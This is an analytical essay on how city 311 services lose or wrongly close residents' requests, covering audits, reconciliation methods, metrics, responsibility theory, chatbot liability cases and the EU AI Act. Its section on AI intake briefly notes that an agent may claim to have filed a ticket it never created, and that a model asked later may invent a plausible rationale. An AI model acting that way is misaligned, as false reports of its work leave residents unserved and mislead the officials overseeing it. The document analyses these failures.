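Some requests never get a record. When Audrey Tang called New York's 311 about an identity card, the operator couldn't open a case number, so Tang would have had little evidence of the call if the feedback had been lost. Voicemail and email carry the same risk. *Multnomah County Responsiveness to Phone and Email Inquiries* (2025), from the county auditor's office, found that 80% of the Oregon county's public-facing offices returned phone calls and 87% responded to emails. These are shares of offices, so they don't show how many callers heard nothing.

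Other requests are recorded, but nobody reads them, like the unopened emails in the Jordan's Principle backlog. In Now Toronto's *Mayor Chow says Toronto staff ignored over 99% of snow service calls*, the mayor calls the city's snow clearing a "systemic failure". Staff may still be able to answer a queued request late, but they can't act on a request to clear snow after the snow has melted.

Staff can also close a request without doing the work. An older audit by the City of Kansas City, Missouri, found that each department decided for itself what "closed" meant. Some closed a request when staff created a work order, and others when an inspector confirmed the repair.

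New York's housing agency closes many heating complaints as duplicates, according to City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of ‘No Heat’ Complaints* (2026). When several tenants in a building report a lack of heat or hot water, the agency treats the first complaint as the primary one and closes the rest when it closes that one. During nine freezing days in January and February 2026, the city received more than 30,000 such complaints and flagged 21,247 as duplicates. It closed nearly 10,000 of those after phoning someone in the building.

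Many of these closures were probably right, since one boiler often heats a whole building and calling the landlord can be the quickest way to get it running. But the agency closed Nicole Gallan's complaint after another tenant said the heat was back, while a broken radiator still left Gallan's bedroom below the legal temperature. After City Limits wrote about the apartment, inspectors returned and issued two violations.

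A chatbot can lose a request by answering it instead of sending it to a department. Suppose a resident reports a sewer smell and the chatbot replies with an article on cleaning drains. If the resident then closes the chat, the software may log the report as an answered question, and no department learns about the smell.

### The Chicago audit

Chicago's 311 receives between 2.2 and 2.3 million requests a year. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's February 2026 *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* explains why residents often can't tell what happened to their requests. The city's software files each request under a predefined category and, for some types, automatically assigns it to a department. The department responds through one or more work orders, each with its own target time, and the request stays open until staff have completed them all.

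For a sewer cave-in, the website first shows the public only one work order, with a target of 20 days, but the full series of work orders has targets that add up to 110 days. A resident who sees no repair on day 21 can't tell whether the city has lost the request or is on schedule.

Duplicate reports cause more confusion. The software is supposed to link reports of the same problem so that everyone who reported it gets the same updates, but it often fails to. It also has no "duplicate" label for closing the extras. Sanitation crews mark them "already completed" or cancel them. Building inspectors and animal control staff choose "no cause", which suggests there was never a problem. One resident wrote that seeing "no cause" on a real problem "makes me feel like I'm being told I made something up."

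Staff notes could clear up some of this, but the public can't see them. In one case, the website marked a pothole request "completed" and referred readers to remarks that weren't shown. According to the hidden note, the crew hadn't filled the pothole because of road construction. Staff in Chicago and other cities warned the auditors that publishing raw notes could confuse people further, so a short explanation written for the resident would probably work better.

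Many of these requests were closed for good reason. For example, closing a duplicate pothole report does no harm if a crew is working on the original. But requests that nobody looked at can also be labeled "cancelled" or "no cause", so the label doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the request.

The audit found that two employees supported more than 40 departments and could suggest changes but not enforce them. Management replied that the employees' unit hadn't existed for several years, although the auditors had interviewed people who said they worked in it. Either way, no city body was responsible for using 311 data to improve services across departments. The 311 office emails departments every month about their open requests, but these emails don't cover requests that somebody has wrongly closed.

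The auditors interviewed staff from the city's 311 service, the leaders of four departments and five alderpersons, went out with crews, and collected more than 100 comments from the public. They didn't evaluate the call centre or count how many requests the city lost. The public comments can't be used to estimate that rate either, because they came only from people who chose to comment. The audit is good evidence of how a dropped request can go unnoticed in Chicago, but not of how often this happens.

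### Testing whether "closed" means resolved

Philadelphia council members raised similar complaints at a hearing that Metro Philadelphia covered. The city's Department of Licenses and Inspections receives more than 20,000 cases a year through 311 and marks about a third of them "unfounded". A deputy commissioner said this was mostly because inspectors had documented no code violation. The label could be correct if someone had removed the trash before the inspector came, but one council member described visiting "unfounded" sites and finding trash everywhere.

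Philadelphia's Streets Department concedes in 6abc's *Unanswered complaints into Philadelphia's 311 center* that it may close some requests in error. The head of Philly311 advised residents who disagreed with a closure to call back for an explanation, which makes residents responsible for finding the city's mistakes.

To count wrongful closures, someone has to file requests and watch what happens. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Finds Flaws and Makes Recommendations for Improvement* (2024) describes six test complaints about illegally parked vehicles, most of which displayed city parking permits. Investigators waited at each site until the police closed the complaint. In three cases, they saw no officer arrive. Four of the six closing messages said the police had taken action "to fix the condition", including the message for one of those three cases.

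The city council had run a larger test in 2021, with 50 complaints about permit misuse. City records showed that the police had responded to all 50 and closed them, but council investigators saw no response to 14, or 28%. At the other 36 sites, officers drove past or stopped briefly without fixing anything. The 28% rate probably doesn't apply to potholes, because many permit holders are police officers or other city employees, and the responding officers may be lenient with them.

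Some cities now want more proof before staff close a request. 311 Toronto (2025) was working on prompts that require departments to give a reason and add pictures. Baltimore Brew's *Mayor Scott announces overhaul of Baltimore 311 and CitiStat* (2025) reports that the city had fixed errors that closed requests too early and planned to use before-and-after photos for some types of request. New York's investigators recommended that police provide an officer's identification number, a photo and a fuller explanation. A photo is useful evidence that someone visited, but it can't show that a repaired drain will still work the next day.

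### Finding the missing requests

A city can look for silent drops by comparing the number of requests it received with the number it can account for, a method called reconciliation. For example, it could take 1,000 requests from March and check their status at the end of June.

| Status on record | Requests |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 700 |
| Accepted by another institution | 150 |
| Refused with reasons | 50 |
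| Open, with an owner | 60 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 |

Staff should trace each of the 40 requests that may have been dropped without a decision. The city then has to check the 700 recorded as resolved, because some may not have been. Suppose it picks 100 of them at random and finds that 8 were not resolved. At that rate, about 56 of the 700 are unresolved. Adding the 40 possible drops brings the total to about 96, or nearly one request in ten.

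Eight failures in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, or about 30 to 105 of the 700 requests. The reviewers should also separate requests closed without any work from repairs that failed. If a crew filled a pothole and it reopened a week later, the repair failed, but the city didn't drop the request.

The 1,000 requests should come from phone logs, inboxes, web forms and chat transcripts, because a count of tickets would leave out every request that nobody opened a ticket for.

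The city also has to count consistently. A request that needs five work orders counts as one request, and a message that reports a broken streetlight and a blocked drain counts as two. Each duplicate should keep its own entry so the city can check whether the person who sent it got an answer. For each of the 150 requests accepted by another institution, staff should look for a matching entry in that institution's records.

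Reviewers can find more failures by sampling suspicious closures more heavily, but then they have to weight the results. Suppose 100 of the 700 requests were closed as duplicates, and reviewers check 50 of those and 50 of the other 600. They find 15 failures among the duplicates and 2 among the rest. That gives an estimate of 30 failures among all the duplicates and 24 among the others, or 54 in total. Applying the combined rate of 17% to all 700 requests would instead give 119.

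Someone outside the department that closed the request should check the outcome by phoning the requester or visiting the site. Otherwise, the department may simply confirm its own records.

### Measures that reward lost requests

A city's performance figures can improve when it loses requests. Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023) reports that some departments closed tickets before completing them. The city's auditor suggested that staff may have been trying to meet a target for the percentage of requests closed on time. Closing a ticket early raises that percentage whether or not anyone does the work.

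In Dallas, a department can meet its deadlines while the resident is still waiting. When a department can't handle a request, staff close it as complete and create a new one for another department, with a new deadline, according to the Dallas City Auditor's *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026). The resident gets an email about each step, but neither email explains the transfer.

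One request about parking-space markings had a target of 10 business days. Departments transferred it four times, and after 25 business days the city concluded that the property owner was responsible. Another resident waited 20 days for a new trash cart while departments transferred that request four times. Departments met nine of ten deadlines across the two cases, but neither resident got a result within the time the city first promised.

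The city eventually gave both residents a result, so these requests weren't silent drops. Only about 5% of Dallas requests involved a transfer, and the sanitation department said most of its transfers were planned steps in a longer job. Still, the city could report the time from the first request to the final result alongside each department's time. It should also record why each transfer happened, since 45% of the transfers the auditor sampled had no explanation.

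Satisfaction scores can also be misleading, because residents can be happy with the operator who took their request even if the problem, such as an abandoned car, hasn't been fixed. Philly311 reported that 93% of survey respondents were satisfied, but they were rating the call centre's staff. In 2024, departments met their target times in only about 57% of cases.

A common measure for chatbots is the share of contacts handled without staff. It counts a conversation as a success if it ends without a transfer, even if the person gave up. The table compares two invented chatbots that each receive 1,000 requests.

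| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without staff | 600 | 600 |
| Ended without a result | 100 | 20 |
| Transferred to staff | 300 | 380 |
| Share handled without staff | 70% | 62% |

Chatbot A scores eight points higher only because it lost 80 more requests. It also appears cheaper because those 80 people took up no staff time. If a city rewards its supplier for this score, the supplier has a reason to make the transfer button harder to find. Repeat contacts, the measure used at Alibaba, miss people who don't try again, so the city also needs to follow up a random sample of conversations that ended without a transfer.

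### Does AI make silent drops rarer?

Software that alerts staff to unopened messages and missed deadlines can prevent some requests from being lost before a department sees them. Most of this doesn't need a language model, though one can help by recognising a request inside a long email.

AI can also check whether a closure was justified. Vital City's *Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?* describes software that monitored 21 city camera feeds for a week and filed a 311 complaint whenever it detected illegal parking, for a total of 588 complaints. In more than 52% of the cases that police closed, vehicles were parked illegally at the time of closure. Some may have arrived after the original vehicle left, so the figure isn't a rate of wrongful closures. But police closed about 9% of the complaints in less than a minute, which makes a site visit unlikely.

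Most of the failures in New York's tests were requests that departments closed without doing the work. Better intake does little to prevent this, and may make it more common if more requests reach the same number of crews. Grouping duplicates automatically is also risky. A language model could link complaints that use different words, but it might treat Gallan's broken radiator and a neighbour's failed boiler as the same problem because both appear as "no heat". The software can send one inspector for both complaints, but it should keep each one open until the tenant who made it confirms the heat is back or an inspector checks that apartment.

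Chatbots can make a lost request harder to notice because a fluent answer may convince people that they have filed a report. An agent may also tell someone it has sent a ticket when it hasn't. To prevent this, ordinary code should check that the ticket exists before the agent confirms it, and give the person the case number. Reviewers can also search chat transcripts for requests that never became tickets, which they can't do with unrecorded calls.

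AI intake will probably leave fewer messages unread, but its overall effect on the number of requests that disappear without a decision is uncertain. The Chicago, Dallas and New York investigations didn't compare how many requests were lost before and after a city introduced AI intake. A city could make that comparison by running the same reconciliation before launch and again a few months later.

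### Who stops reporting

People who have had requests ignored may stop making them. At the Philadelphia hearing, Councilmember Rue Landau said constituents had "given up on trying to use 311 to solve their problems". Neferteri Raynor, a resident, testified that filing another ticket was pointless when the city marked unresolved problems as resolved. Some respondents to the Chicago survey also said unclear closures had discouraged them from using the app.

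Giving up harms some people more than others. Chicago residents can ask their alderperson's office what happened to a request, but according to the audit, not everyone is able or willing to do so. In New York, a tenant advocate told City Limits that calling repeatedly gets people an inspector. Tenants who complain anonymously because they fear their landlord are at a disadvantage, because the agency is more likely to group a complaint with others if it has no apartment number.

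Even if a city drops requests at the same rate everywhere, the results can be unequal. Suppose two neighbourhoods each report 100 broken streetlights and the city drops 20 of the reports from each. Residents of the first neighbourhood report 18 of those 20 lights again, while residents of the second report only 6 again. If the city drops one in five of these repeat reports, about 6 lights stay broken in the first neighbourhood and about 15 in the second.

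The first neighbourhood will have filed 118 reports and the second 106. A department that assigns crews by the number of complaints would send more crews to the neighbourhood with fewer broken lights. These numbers are invented, but the error could occur wherever a city treats complaints as a measure of need.

The Philadelphia and Chicago accounts don't show how many people stop reporting, and a survey of current 311 users would miss many of those who have stopped. A city could compare how often people make another request after it fixes the problem with how often they do so after it closes the request without doing the work. It could also send inspectors to a random selection of streets to count unreported problems.

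## Who answers for a misrouted request

When a city finds a lost request, it also has to work out who should answer for the loss, which several people may have contributed to. In an invented example, a city moves responsibility for indoor sewage smells from its housing inspectors to its sewer department on January 1, but nobody updates the directory its 311 service uses. On March 2, a resident tells the 311 assistant, an AI agent built by a vendor, that her basement smells of sewage and that dirty water is coming up through the floor drain. The directory still lists indoor smells under the housing inspectors, and it lists rising water under the sewer department.

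The agent's instructions require it to pass such conflicts to a reviewer, but it misses this one. It sends the report to the housing inspectors and tells the resident that someone will visit by March 9. On March 4, a clerk in the housing department sees that the job now belongs to the sewer department and closes the report without returning it or telling the resident. On March 11, the drain overflows and ruins $3,000 worth of her belongings.

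Asking who is responsible for this could mean any of four things:

- What caused the misrouting and the loss that followed?
- Whose task was it to prevent them?
- Who is legally liable?
- Who must now put things right?

The agent, the directory and the clerk all helped cause the loss. If the city had assigned someone to keep the directory current, that person was partly responsible for preventing it. Liability depends on the law and on the city's contract with the vendor. The 311 team has to put things right, because under a first-contact rule it holds the request until another department accepts it. Santoni de Sio (2021) similarly separates culpability from moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm.

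Confusing these questions makes it easy to avoid all of them. "The directory was out of date" is a correct answer to the question about causes, but it doesn't get the drain cleared. The 311 team should act before anyone settles the other three questions. It can reopen the report under its original date, get the sewer department to accept it, and tell the resident what went wrong. It should also look for every other report the agent has routed using the same directory line since January 1.

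### When everyone contributed a little

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson argues that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility, and instead asks what each person caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

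The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. In the basement case, all three contributions pass this test, because a sewer crew would have come in time if the directory had been correct, the agent had been more careful, or the clerk had returned the report.

The test fails when two mistakes would each have been enough to cause the loss. Suppose returned reports go to an inbox that the 311 team never reads. The clerk can say that returning the report would have made no difference because nobody would have read it, and the 311 team can say the same about reading the inbox because the clerk returned nothing. If both excuses work, nobody caused the loss. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, therefore uses a modified test, which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient cause. The clerk and the 311 team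 both caused the loss under that test.

Thompson holds that ignorance isn't an excuse either if the person should have expected that kind of mistake. The official who ordered the January change couldn't have foreseen this particular report, but any competent official should know that directories go out of date after a reorganisation.

Thompson concedes that this approach still has a limit. Each mistake may be minor compared with the harm they produce together, so even after everyone has accepted a fair share of the blame, some of the harm remains unaccounted for. The best response is for the organisation to assign responsibility for the system in advance, by naming an overseer who must monitor how it works and change it, or recommend changes, when it is likely to fail. If the overseer neglects this duty, people know whom to blame, however many others contributed to the accident.

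For intake, this would mean naming an official to keep the directory current and check what happens to rejected reports. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but notes that these aims conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. A 311 manager may know which departments close reports improperly but depend on their goodwill. The overseer also needs the power to enforce changes, which the employees supporting Chicago's 311 departments lacked.

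An overseer's first job would be to find the most useful fix, which may not involve the person most to blame. Suppose the city gets 200 reports like this a year. The agent misroutes 95% of them with the old directory and would misroute 10% with a correct one. The housing department wrongly closes 30% of the misrouted reports it receives.

| Change | Reports misrouted | Reports wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
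| None | 190 | 57 |
| Correct the directory | 20 | 6 |
| Make returns routine, so the department wrongly closes only 2% | 190 | About 4 |

Making returns routine saves slightly more reports, but 190 residents still wait while their reports pass through the wrong department. The city should make both changes, and it can do so without deciding whether the clerk or the directory was more at fault.

Some organisations prefer reviews that blame nobody. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided naming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson objects that an account without individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. Both positions have some merit in a 311 service, since clerks may hide mistakes if every review ends in discipline. A review can name the person who must fix the directory without punishing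 whoever let it go out of date.

### When nobody seems to be in control

Another worry with AI is that there may be nobody to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manual states what the machine will do. Operators who follow the manual accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. This arrangement fails when a machine learns during use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

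One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes no one can justly be held responsible.

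The argument applies only partly to the basement case. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would overlook this particular conflict, but it was predictable that the agent would send indoor smells to the housing inspectors, because it followed the directory. The city also controlled whether anyone tested the agent, updated its records and checked on rejected reports. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

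In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the duty to explain one's conduct to those it has harmed. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to say the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an explanation, though he may deserve no blame. If an autonomous lorry hits someone, the engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users may all meet the same two conditions.

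Some philosophers reject this. David Shoemaker, whom Kiener cites, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would exclude the careful driver. Kiener admits that his own argument isn't conclusive and presents it as the best explanation of what people owe each other after such an accident. His conclusion is persuasive for a public service even without the theory. A city that invites people to report sewage takes on a duty to handle those reports with care, and it can explain what happened to a report without first deciding that an employee was at fault.

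However, a resident can be as frustrated when several parties are answerable as when none is. The vendor may refer her to the city, the city to the housing department, and the department back to the vendor. One institution therefore has to collect the explanations it needs from the others and give her a complete answer on everyone's behalf. That should be the city, since she reported the problem to its 311 service and may never have heard of the vendor.

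### When the nearest employee takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, because the blame falls on a human who had little control over it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because wrong information led them to think there was too much of it, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but a relief valve had stuck open, the control room had no direct gauge of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

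The best reply to Elish's account builds on her concession that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse. People with limited control still have some, and an organisation that excuses every employee who works with automation gives them less reason to pay attention. Blame should match what the person could see, what they could change and how much time they had.

By that standard, the housing clerk deserves some of the blame. The clerk knew that the sewer department now handled indoor smells and could have used a button to return the report, but closed it instead. If the software had offered only a "close" button, most of the blame would belong to whoever designed or approved the form.

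Suppose the city had asked a 311 employee to approve all of the agent's assignments, 400 per eight-hour shift. The employee would have 72 seconds to check each one against the same outdated directory. If the city blamed that employee for approving the report, it would create a moral crumple zone. The same could happen to an overseer of the kind Thompson recommends if the city gave that person a title but no budget or authority.

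### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have started to decide who is liable when a chatbot gets something wrong. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In its reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

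Moffatt booked flights both ways for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show five things: Air Canada owed a duty of care, it made a misleading statement, it did so negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and the reliance caused a loss. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found all five. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

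Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though Air Canada hadn't put it in those terms. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

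The principle that an institution can't blame its own software should apply to a city too. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply because the Civil Resolution Tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. A resident who reports a blocked drain isn't buying anything from the city, so a court would need another basis for a duty. Many legal systems also restrict when people can sue public bodies.

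The claim was also about a false statement, but an agent can misroute a request without stating anything. In the basement case, the resident could argue that she relied on the promise of a visit by March 9 and would otherwise have called a plumber or moved her belongings. She could not make that argument if the agent had misrouted her report and said nothing.

Air Canada's defence was also weak. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms it didn't supply. The legal standard was reasonable care, so a city that could show it had tested its agent and corrected known errors might win a similar case. The decision also carries limited weight as a precedent. According to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the tribunal handles certain claims worth up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't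 bind the courts.

### Rulings since Moffatt

German courts reached similar conclusions in 2026. On May 12, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot scheduled appointments and answered questions. The chatbot had given the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they didn't hold (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The clinic argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. The court rejected that defence under unfair competition law and ordered the clinic to stop the false statements. The judgment was not yet final in June.

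In June, another German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign it might be unreliable, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as the kind of accountability AI needs.

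Both cases make it harder for an institution to rely on a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", at least when it has published a specific falsehood. But they concern false statements by private companies, and neither court had to decide what a city owes someone whose report it sent to the wrong department.

These rulings also don't settle how the city and its vendor should share the cost. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects courts to place the risk on the company using an AI tool, particularly in consumer claims, but thinks it will be more complicated when one company builds the tool and another uses it. In the basement case, the vendor can blame the city's directory, and the city can blame the agent for missing the conflict. If compensation is due, the city should pay the resident and then seek a share from the vendor. Their contract should specify who pays for errors caused by the city's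 records, the vendor's software, or both.

A resident without a good legal claim may do better with an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies. On January 12, 2026, England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman launched an AI intake assistant that helps people complain and tells them which matters the ombudsman can and can't look at, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants* (2026). The ombudsman says it tested the assistant thoroughly. But if the assistant wrongly tells someone that the ombudsman can't look at their complaint, they may never submit it, so the ombudsman should let people file a complaint whatever the assistant tells them.

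### Emergency calls and triage under the EU AI Act

Legislation can also set duties before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including automatic logs and human oversight. These systems include AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities among them, as well as AI for emergency patient triage.

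The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret this class broadly. A program that listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even though a human makes the decision. Seattle's prompts for 911 dispatchers work in much the same way, so a similar system in Europe would probably be high-risk. So would software that ranks patients in an emergency department, or a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Programs that schedule medical appointments or only transcribe emergency calls aren't in the class.

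Ordinary routing gets much lighter treatment. For public benefits, the European Commission does not class a system as high-risk if it only identifies which body or person should assess an application, on the reasoning that naming an assessor is different from judging eligibility. This distinction is workable, since without it a simple mail-sorting program could be high-risk. But it does not account for the harm misrouting can do. A person whose application goes to the wrong office may wait months for money they are entitled to.

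The exemption also depends on the system doing nothing else. If it ranks applications for income support by priority, the draft guidelines class it as high-risk. A system that turns applicants away because no institution is responsible for them might also be high-risk, since it would in effect be denying them the benefit. The European Commission says its examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

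These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules for emergency calls and triage were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in amendments signed on July 8.

| System | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Emergency-call, dispatch and triage systems in the class described above | December 2, 2027 |
| Triage tools that are high-risk because they are medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
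| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

An older system here is one already on the market or in use when the relevant duties start. A public emergency centre that installs call-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. A private hospital might never have to comply if its older triage software never changes significantly. Until the duties apply, an institution that wants a reliable record of its agent's decisions will often have to require one in its contracts.

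### A record that makes fault traceable

In *Moffatt*, the evidence mattered as much as the law. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada didn't provide evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed it would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. People who call a 311 service can't take a screenshot, so the city has to keep the record for them.

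The record needs six entries for each assignment. In the basement case, they would look like this:

| Entry | Basement case |
|---|---|
| Request | The resident's own words about the smell and the rising water, March 2 |
| Rule relied on | "Indoor sewage smells: housing inspectors", last checked two years ago |
| Confidence | 0.93 |
| Options rejected | Sewer department, because the agent treated the report as only a smell |
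| Acceptance | None; the housing department closed the report on March 4 |
| Notice to the person | Visit promised by March 9; no message after the closure |

An investigator can use these six entries to find all three mistakes in a few minutes. The age of the rule points to a mistake in the directory, the rejected option to one by the agent, and the missing acceptance to one by the housing department. The last entry shows that nobody corrected the promise made to the resident.

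The software has to save the record at the time of the decision, because a language model asked weeks later why it chose a department may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. Ordinary code should store the exact directory entry, the model version and the model's instructions, since any of them may have changed by the time a complaint arrives. It should also record who wrote the rule, because in *Context2Agent Bench* the unsupported owners came from the builder models, not the support agents.

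With a good record, the city can also test explanations of the cause. Because the agent's answers can vary, the city can give it the same report 20 times with the old directory and 20 times with the corrected one. If the agent picks the housing inspectors 19 times with the old directory and once with the new one, the directory error was the main cause. If it still picks them 12 times with the corrected directory, the vendor also has a problem to fix. The test can't show what the clerk would have done, so someone still has to interview the people involved.

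The city should check the confidence entry against past results. If the agent correctly routes only 70% of the requests it scores at 0.93, the official who set its threshold for routing without review bears some responsibility for the errors.

The city should hold its own copy of the record, because otherwise the vendor controls the evidence about its own mistakes. The resident should get a case number, the name of the department and the reason for the assignment. If the reason given is "smell only", she can point out that the water is also rising.

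### Would liability make systems too cautious?

If an institution has to pay for its software's mistakes, it may escalate almost everything to protect itself. Designers already favour safer kinds of error. Matthias describes a lung cancer program built to make missed cancers very unlikely, even though this meant more false alarms, and thinks its programmers chose correctly. That choice makes sense when a missed case could kill someone, but escalating ordinary pothole reports would mostly lengthen the queue.

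Liability can lead the system to escalate requests that it would route more accurately than a reviewer. In the earlier example, a misrouting wasted 40 minutes, a check took 5, and the reviewer was right 90% of the time, so the system could guess whenever its confidence exceeded 0.775. If liability leads the city to count each software mistake as 400 lost minutes and each reviewer mistake as 40, escalating still takes 9 minutes on average. The system should then guess only when (1 − p) × 400 is less than 9, or when its confidence exceeds 0.9775. A request that the software has a 97% chance of routing correctly would go to a reviewer with a 90% chance. This would reduce the city's risk of lawsuits but make the resident more likely to end up with the wrong department.

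Suppose a reviewer's mistakes also count as 400 minutes. Escalating then counts as 5 + 0.10 × 400 = 45 minutes, and the threshold falls to 0.8875. By the earlier formula, q − c_l/c_w, the threshold cannot exceed q, the reviewer's chance of being right, however large the liability becomes. The distortion comes from punishing software errors more heavily than human ones. An institution should therefore be liable on the same terms whether a person or a program made the mistake. It should also be liable for harmful delays, so that it gains nothing by leaving requests in a reviewer's queue.

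This doesn't remove every incentive to be defensive. A manager may still escalate a request so that a reviewer takes the blame, which would make the reviewer one of Elish's crumple zones. Separating answerability from blame helps, because staff have less reason to pass decisions on just to protect themselves if the city routinely explains and corrects its mistakes without first looking for someone to punish. A city could check whether fear of liability is changing its behaviour by comparing its escalation rates for requests of similar difficulty before and after a costly claim.

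Institutions may also keep fewer records to limit their liability, since a detailed log can be used against them. The adverse inference in *Moffatt* discourages this. If courts and ombudsmen assume the worst about missing entries and give institutions credit for finding and correcting their own mistakes, keeping a full record becomes the safer choice.
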